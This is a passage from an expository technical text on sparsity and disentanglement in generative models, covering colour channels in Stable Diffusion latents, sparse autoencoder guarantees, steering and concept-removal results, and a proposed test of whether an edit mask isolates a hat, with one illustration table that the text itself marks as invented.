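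The digit feedback came from one row and one column of the grid of shapes and colours, or 19 of the 100 combinations, but the model learned to generate all 100. For the main test, Shao and colleagues paired each shape with a colour it never had in training. Standard VAEs sometimes reconstructed a digit in its training colour. On 3D Shapes, they mostly got the colour right but often drew the shape that had that colour in training. The new model made such errors much less often. Linear classifiers trained only on its codes for the biased data reached 100% accuracy on the new combinations in the best runs.

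Most of the baselines were unsupervised, so their failure was expected, because such methods cannot learn that shape and colour are separate when the two are completely correlated. The stronger result is that a few hundred examples were enough for the method to generalise to combinations that neither the training data nor the feedback contained. The method used no sparsity penalty. The feedback separated shape from colour, which a penalty cannot do under complete correlation.

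### Where Stable Diffusion keeps colour

The calculation at the start of this section also assumed that a mask can block colour without blocking the hat, but this depends on the generator. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, generates a compressed version of a picture, which a VAE decoder then expands. The compressed version has four channels, each a grid of 64 × 64 numbers. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (Arias, Solà and colleagues, 2025) examines what each channel represents.

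They first encoded 300 plain-coloured pictures and averaged each channel over the grid. Three directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these averages: one for intensity, one from green to magenta, and one from blue to orange. They then encoded 80 grey pictures of geometric patterns and measured how much of the patterns' structure the decoder could recover from each channel alone, with the others set to zero.

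| Channel | What it mainly carries | Structure recovered from this channel alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intensity and shape | 72% |
| 2 | Intensity and coarse shape | Under 5% |
| 3 | Hue | Under 5% |
| 4 | Hue and shape | 56% |

Channel 2 did better on patterns with broad features, where it recovered 28%. The percentages come from a narrow range of similarity scores, from 0.35 with all channels at zero to only 0.49 with all four in use. The other three channels together still recovered 90% without channel 4, so the shape information in channel 4 is largely duplicated in them.

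How well a mask over channels can protect a colour depends on the colour. Channel 3 carries little shape, so blocking it should protect some hues with little effect on the hat. But a coat turns ginger along the blue–orange direction, which relies mostly on channel 4. If an edit needs channel 4 to draw the hat's outline, the mask has to leave it open, and the reward for a ginger coat can then act through it. Raising λ can't help, because the same mask entry controls both the outline and the coat colour. The two hue directions also share channels. According to the weights that Arias and colleagues report, changing channel 4 by one unit moves a plain colour by 0.80 along the blue–orange direction and 0.57 along the green–magenta direction.

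Colour thus occupies few dimensions without being sparse. Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, found the same in FLUX, a newer text-to-image model. Plain colours filled three dimensions of its latent space, which correspond roughly to hue, saturation and lightness. They could recolour objects and keep most of the picture by moving along these dimensions during generation. The structural similarity to the original, measured in greyscale so that colour doesn't count, was 0.59, compared with 0.46 when they named the colour in the prompt. A perfect match would score 1, so these edits still changed more than colour.

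Plain pictures contain no shapes, so they cannot be used to test whether the colour dimensions also carry shape. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, used natural photographs and added a constant to one channel at a time in the VAEs of five image generators. Small constants changed only the colour, while larger ones also altered edges and textures. It may therefore be possible to change a coat's colour slightly without affecting its edges or textures, but not to change it from black to ginger in the same model.

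In their explanation, colour separates because its uncorrelated directions across natural scenes are brightness, red–green and blue–yellow, and an efficient encoder tends to find them. When Santamaria and colleagues trained autoencoders with only three channels, each channel closely matched one of these directions. With more channels, several could turn a picture green, and most moved it along a mixture of colours. An L1 penalty on the raw channels is therefore applied in the wrong coordinates. A user could first rotate the channels so that three directions carry colour, as both groups did for their edits, before applying the mask. The penalty could then set a separate colour entry to zero, though the reward for ginger coats would remain.

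### A test with controlled correlation

Existing experiments each cover part of the question. Lachapelle and colleagues' L1 method still separated the factors of 3D Shapes well when the correlation between them was raised as high as 0.99. But they scored the recovered factors rather than edited pictures, and their varied tasks are the most favorable case. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between two concepts and measured edits, but in language models rather than pictures. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares an image diffusion model with and without sparsity penalties, but it too scores the latent code rather than edited pictures. The better of two penalties raised the disentanglement score from 0.90 to 0.95 on one data set and made almost no difference on two others.

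A decisive test would use rendered pictures, so that the true colour and shape are known, and would set the gap in colour between pictures with and without the target to 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. At each gap, a researcher would train the same generator with several penalty weights, including zero, and leave some combinations of target and colour out of the training data. The researcher would then measure how often edits meant to produce the missing combinations change the colour. All versions of the generator would need to add the target equally clearly.

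If the first view is right, a modest penalty should keep the colour fixed at every gap below 1. If the reward for matching the data matters as much as the calculation suggests, the weight needed should rise with the gap, and at large gaps the penalty should weaken the target before it is strong enough to keep the colour fixed. Another set of runs could add 100 pictures with colour labels, or a second task that depends only on colour. If the second view is right, either addition should help more than any change in the weight, and at a gap of 1 only such an addition should keep the colour fixed.

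## What this means for interpreting learned representations

Sparsity alone does not show that the six coordinates a hat mask keeps, out of a generator's 512, represent only hats. Nor does it show this for an SAE feature that is active whenever a picture contains a hat. It supports a weaker conclusion, and which one depends on which quantity training kept small, because researchers call three different properties "sparse".

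### Three kinds of sparsity

Input sparsity means that each picture or text activates few features, as in an SAE. Task sparsity means that each task uses few coordinates, as with an L1-penalised mask. Output sparsity means that each coordinate affects few outputs, such as pixels or film ratings, as in the sparse VAE of Moran and colleagues or under the Jacobian penalty of Rhodes and Lee. A code can have any one of these properties without the other two:

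| Coordinates and task | Each is inactive in most pictures | The task uses few | Each changes few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 features, one for each kind of weather; detect bad weather | Yes | No | No |
| One coordinate for brightness; brighten the picture | No | Yes | No |
| 50 coordinates for details of the eyes; identify the breed | No | No | Yes |

Input sparsity describes each picture with few features, but may use different ones for a beret and a top hat. Task sparsity shows which coordinates a readout or an edit uses, but not what else changes with them. Output sparsity directly limits the effects of a change, so it comes closest to what someone editing an image wants. However, a few pixels can still reflect several factors, such as a hat's shape and its colour.

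### What the SAE objective guarantees

An SAE takes a vector x of activations from a trained model and computes features z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, training minimises

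E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁].

Fixing the length of the decoder directions in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) prevents training from lowering the L1 penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Other SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active features, or keep only the K largest activations for each input.

This objective has no term for tasks, for edits or for how the model's later layers respond. Researchers who want to steer the model add a mask after training. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set one feature to a chosen value α with

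z′ = z ⊙ (1 − m) + αm,

where m is 1 for that feature and 0 for all others. No mask that does anything could be sparser, but nobody has trained it to leave other factors alone.

Most of the guarantees from earlier sections do not carry over to SAEs. Theorem 2 compares codes that produce the same task values, but SAE training uses no task values. The theorem also assumes that the observations preserve all information about the factors, whereas researchers use SAEs because they expect a model to represent more features than its activations have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a theorem about linear codes also excludes this case, and that a wider SAE supplies more candidate directions but does not show that the model uses them. The SAE objective also does not provide the many tasks with a shared encoder that the multi-task theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues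 needs, or the measurements depending on a single factor that the anchor features of Moran and colleagues need.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a large enough SAE can recover all the true features if they are independent, no two point partly in the same direction, and they are so rare that two are almost never active together. Under these conditions, if the SAE has exactly as many features as there are true ones, recovering them is the only optimal solution.

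Unless features are active extremely rarely, an SAE can fail to recover them even when it reconstructs the activations perfectly. One of their examples has three features, which could stand for a hat (0.5), glasses (1.0) and a tie (0.8). The hat has its own dimension, while the glasses and the tie point in opposite directions along a second one, so the activations are (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns 0.5 for the hat, 0.2 for the glasses and 0 for the tie. This reproduces the activations exactly, but it misses the tie and makes the glasses look weaker than the hat. No method could recover the original values from these activations alone, because the second activation contains only the difference between the glasses and the tie. The guarantee is therefore of little use for language models, where hundreds of features may be active at once.

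### Concept graphs from causal minimality

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Beyond the Black Box*, which examines when a generative model's internal concepts must match the true ones. They arrange visual concepts in levels, from abstract ones that the text prompt influences directly to fine details. A high-level concept depends on its parts, so "bicycle" applies only if the wheels, frame and handlebars fit together. Their guiding principle, causal minimality, is that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data, where "simplest" means having few links between concepts.

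Kong and colleagues prove that every concept at every level is identifiable, up to order and an invertible change of scale, if certain conditions hold. The main condition is that, for every concept, some set of higher-level concepts has only that concept in common. For example, "cat face" might depend on eyes and whiskers, and "owl face" on eyes and a beak, so they share only the eyes. The distribution of the parts must also vary enough with the higher-level concept, and the learned model must not give any concept more parts than it really has.

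The proof starts with the text and works down. Each word in the prompt identifies the group of concepts it influences, and the overlaps between groups isolate single concepts. Those concepts then serve as the words for the next level down. The reasoning is the same as in the example of overlapping tasks, where only the coat belonged to both the heat task and the visibility task. It also has the same limit. Kong and colleagues point out that if "Knight" and "Horse" always occur together, a model learns them as one concept, and only data in which they appear separately can help.

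If the theorem applies, each learned concept depends on a single true concept, so changing one learned concept does not change the others at the same level. The theorem would then support editing learned representations as well as reading them.

Kong and colleagues apply the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which produces a picture by removing noise in many steps. They train Top-K SAEs at an early, a middle and a late step, then use a standard causal discovery algorithm to link the features in graphs. In one graph, an early feature covers a cat's whole face, a middle one covers the centre of the face, and a late one covers the eyes. Changing the whole-face feature alters the facial structure and fur, while changing the eye feature alters only the eyes.

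The theorem motivates this procedure but does not certify the features it finds. It limits the links between concepts, which is close to task sparsity, whereas a Top-K SAE limits how many features are active at each location in a picture. Kong and colleagues treat the SAE as an approximation to the condition, and the user still has to choose K. On 100 pictures of pandas, they measured how much the regions covered by different features overlapped, and how much of the picture the features covered together:

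| Active features (K) | Overlap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.089 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.235 | 37% |

The middle setting was best on both measures. Its advantage over K = 4 is clearer in coverage than in overlap, where it is small compared with the variation between pictures.

### Steering visual concepts

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) also trained separate SAEs for different steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled each feature with the objects that overlapped the region where it was active. They could roughly predict the finished picture's layout from these features before the first step was complete, when the model's output still showed nothing recognisable.

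They then changed the features. In one test, they tried to confine each of ten objects, such as a dog or a book, to a chosen quarter of the picture. In another, they tried to add one of three styles, such as a cartoon look, and counted any increase in the picture's similarity to the style's description as a success. The last column gives the perceptual distance between the pictures before and after the style edit.

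| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Change in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Random placement of an object would succeed 25% of the time, so the early features clearly influence layout. The style results are weaker because an edit with no systematic effect would raise the similarity about half the time, but 93% is well above that, and the example pictures kept their composition. The same feature label can therefore support a claim about control at one stage and not at another.

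Some features appeared at the corners or edges of pictures regardless of what the pictures showed. A Top-K limit fixes the number of active features, even if a picture contains fewer concepts. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the SAE uses these corner and edge features to reduce its error when there aren't enough meaningful features to reach that number.

The most striking results come from removing a concept. In *Concept Steerers*, Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used it to push prompts away from nudity. On a set of risky prompts, the rate of nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%. Kong and colleagues' method reached 0.25%, and a plain negative prompt, which tells the model what to avoid, reached 0.74%. On one set of adversarial prompts, however, the rate was 24% with the negative prompt and 2% with the SAE. Kim and Ghadiyaram's edit adds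 or subtracts everything the SAE extracts from a description of nudity, so its success doesn't show that any single feature isolates the concept.

The evidence on side effects is more mixed. Kong and colleagues' method hardly changed picture quality on ordinary prompts (FID rose from 16.7 to 17.0), but FID doesn't measure whether an individual picture kept its other attributes. Their test of removing Van Gogh's style is more informative. After removal, a language model recognised his style in 30% of the pictures prompted for it, down from 95%, and other artists' styles in 88% of the pictures prompted for them, also down from 95%. The perceptual change was 0.53 for Van Gogh prompts and 0.26 for the others. Removal was therefore selective, but it also visibly altered pictures in other artists' styles, which it should have left unchanged.

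### Splitting and absorption

Even a feature that responds only to hats may not be the model's whole representation of hats. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general hat feature with several specific ones, such as features for berets, top hats and bonnets. Each picture still activates only one of them, so input sparsity is unchanged and the L1 penalty need not rise, and the specific features can reconstruct the activations more accurately. But task sparsity gets worse, because detecting hats in general now requires all of them.

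Absorption creates a less visible gap. Suppose 100 pictures show hats, 30 of them with glasses, and a "hat and glasses" feature has absorbed those 30. The "hat" feature is then active in the other 70 and in no picture without a hat. A researcher who checks only the pictures that activate it will find no errors, but a picture that doesn't activate it may still show a hat. Setting the feature to zero would also leave 30 hats in place.

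Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly, but those examples don't reveal either problem. To find these problems, they need to start from labelled pictures of hats and count how many don't activate the feature.

### Comparisons with simple methods

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so some researchers test whether SAEs help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They fitted an L1-penalised classifier to the SAE features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations.

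One study of 113 tasks chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, with and without sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifiers among the candidates. An SAE classifier was chosen for 14 of the tasks, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. Including them gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy. When the test data differed from the training data, the SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

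One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" when the training and test data were in different languages. Of the eight selected features, one apparently responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant improved the test score by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Evidently, some of the discarded features correlated with the phrase only in the training data. But another task seemed to need all eight.

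*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each layer tested. One of the simplest methods, difference in means, averages the activations of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the resulting direction. It was among the best methods for detection. For steering, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

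This comparison may be unfair to SAEs. The supervised methods learned from 72 positive examples of each concept, while the SAE method used a feature with an automatically generated label. If the label was wrong, the SAE's score reflected the quality of the labelling as much as the quality of the feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation. They matched SAE features to the tags users gave posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, steering scores were about as high as those Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. Selecting features by their effect on the output added little, so features that detected a topic well usually also promoted it. This is the best evidence here against the third view, but the 50 best matches are an easier set of concepts than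 those used to test LoRA.

Prompting still scored higher overall on AxBench, but the features nearly matched it on the concept rating alone, so much of the remaining difference must come from lower ratings for fluency or instruction-following. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage". Steering can therefore be effective without being selective, as Mueller and colleagues also found.

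*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) also reports a favorable result, in a neural network that simulates fluid flow. It applies the same correction procedure in three sets of coordinates. On the main measure, the improvement was 26.1% with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, 16.0% with principal components and 4.1% with the raw coordinates. Only the SAE version brought the predicted flow closer to the target than making no correction. Because the procedure was the same each time, this is good evidence that the SAE's coordinates helped, although the test involved a physical simulation rather than labelled concepts.

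### How well random features do

Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the usual scores can distinguish learned features from random ones. They first packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem is solvable. When some were much more common than others, as in real models, it recovered 43%. Three other popular types recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not show that they had missed most of the features.

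On Gemma-2-2B, they then compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions were partly or wholly random. In a "soft-frozen" SAE, each direction started random and could change during training only if its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

| Score | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
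| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are nearly equal, but soft-frozen directions are not entirely random. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a concept that was originally at right angles to it. The comparison shows that high scores don't require a close match between features and concepts, but learning may still contribute to those scores.

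Completely fixed random directions are a stricter control. On the editing test, which resembles the Paris-to-Japan test of Hoang and colleagues, they scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary SAE. The score averages success at changing the target and at preserving everything else, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Above that baseline, random directions achieved roughly half of the ordinary SAE's gain. This was possible because the test uses labelled examples to train a mask over 73,728 features, and with so many directions available, a mask can combine even random ones into a partly successful edit.

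*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that in tests with known features, researchers usually count a feature as recovered if some sparse autoencoder (SAE) direction is close enough to the true one. This doesn't test what happens when they change that direction.

### A test for "this mask isolates the hat"

These results suggest that a convincing test of a hat mask, say one that keeps six of 512 coordinates in a frozen generator, needs labels for every attribute that matters, such as hat, coat colour, glasses, pose and background. It also needs classifiers that were not used to train the mask. Pictures of the same cats rendered with and without hats can show whether a classifier mistakes a brown hat for brown fur.

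1. Generate 1,000 bareheaded cats and score every attribute before and after the edit.
2. Train the same operator without a penalty, and scale both edits until they add a hat equally often.
3. Draw 20 random masks that also keep six coordinates, and train a new shift for each.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. Leave one combination, such as grey cats in hats, out of all the training data, and test the edit on grey cats.

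*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares steering methods for language models only when they shift the output by the same amount, which is the kind of matching used in step 2.

The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results. Each entry is the percentage of pictures in which the attribute changed. Selectivity is the first row divided by the sum of the next four.

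| Invented results | Sparse mask | No penalty | Random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Coat colour | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Glasses | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Pose | 5 | 7 | 16 |
| Background | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Selectivity | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

With 1,000 pictures, the sampling error on the 6% figure for coat colour is less than one percentage point, so the difference from 24% is real for these two operators. Most of the benefit is in coat colour, and a single overall score would not show this.

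Suppose only four of the 20 random masks could add hats to 80% of the cats at any strength, and the table averages those four. The failure of the other 16 would show that the choice of coordinates matters for producing hats. The low selectivity of the four that succeeded would show that using only six coordinates is not enough to make an edit selective.

Suppose five training runs with the penalty have selectivities between 4.4 and 5.6, and five without it have selectivities between 1.7 and 2.4. If the penalty made no difference, the chance that the five penalised runs would have the five highest selectivities is 1 in 252. The tester should also compare which coordinates the runs chose. If the five masks had only one coordinate in common, the penalty would still produce clean edits, but it would be wrong to call any one set of six "the hat coordinates".

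Finally, suppose the sparse edit adds a hat in 76% of pictures of grey cats but changes the coat colour in 38%. The operator has then learned part of the link between hats and coat colour, and the 6% in the table was low because most of the test cats already had colours that often appear with hats in the training data. The tester could report that the penalty reduces unwanted changes for familiar combinations, but not that the mask isolates the hat.
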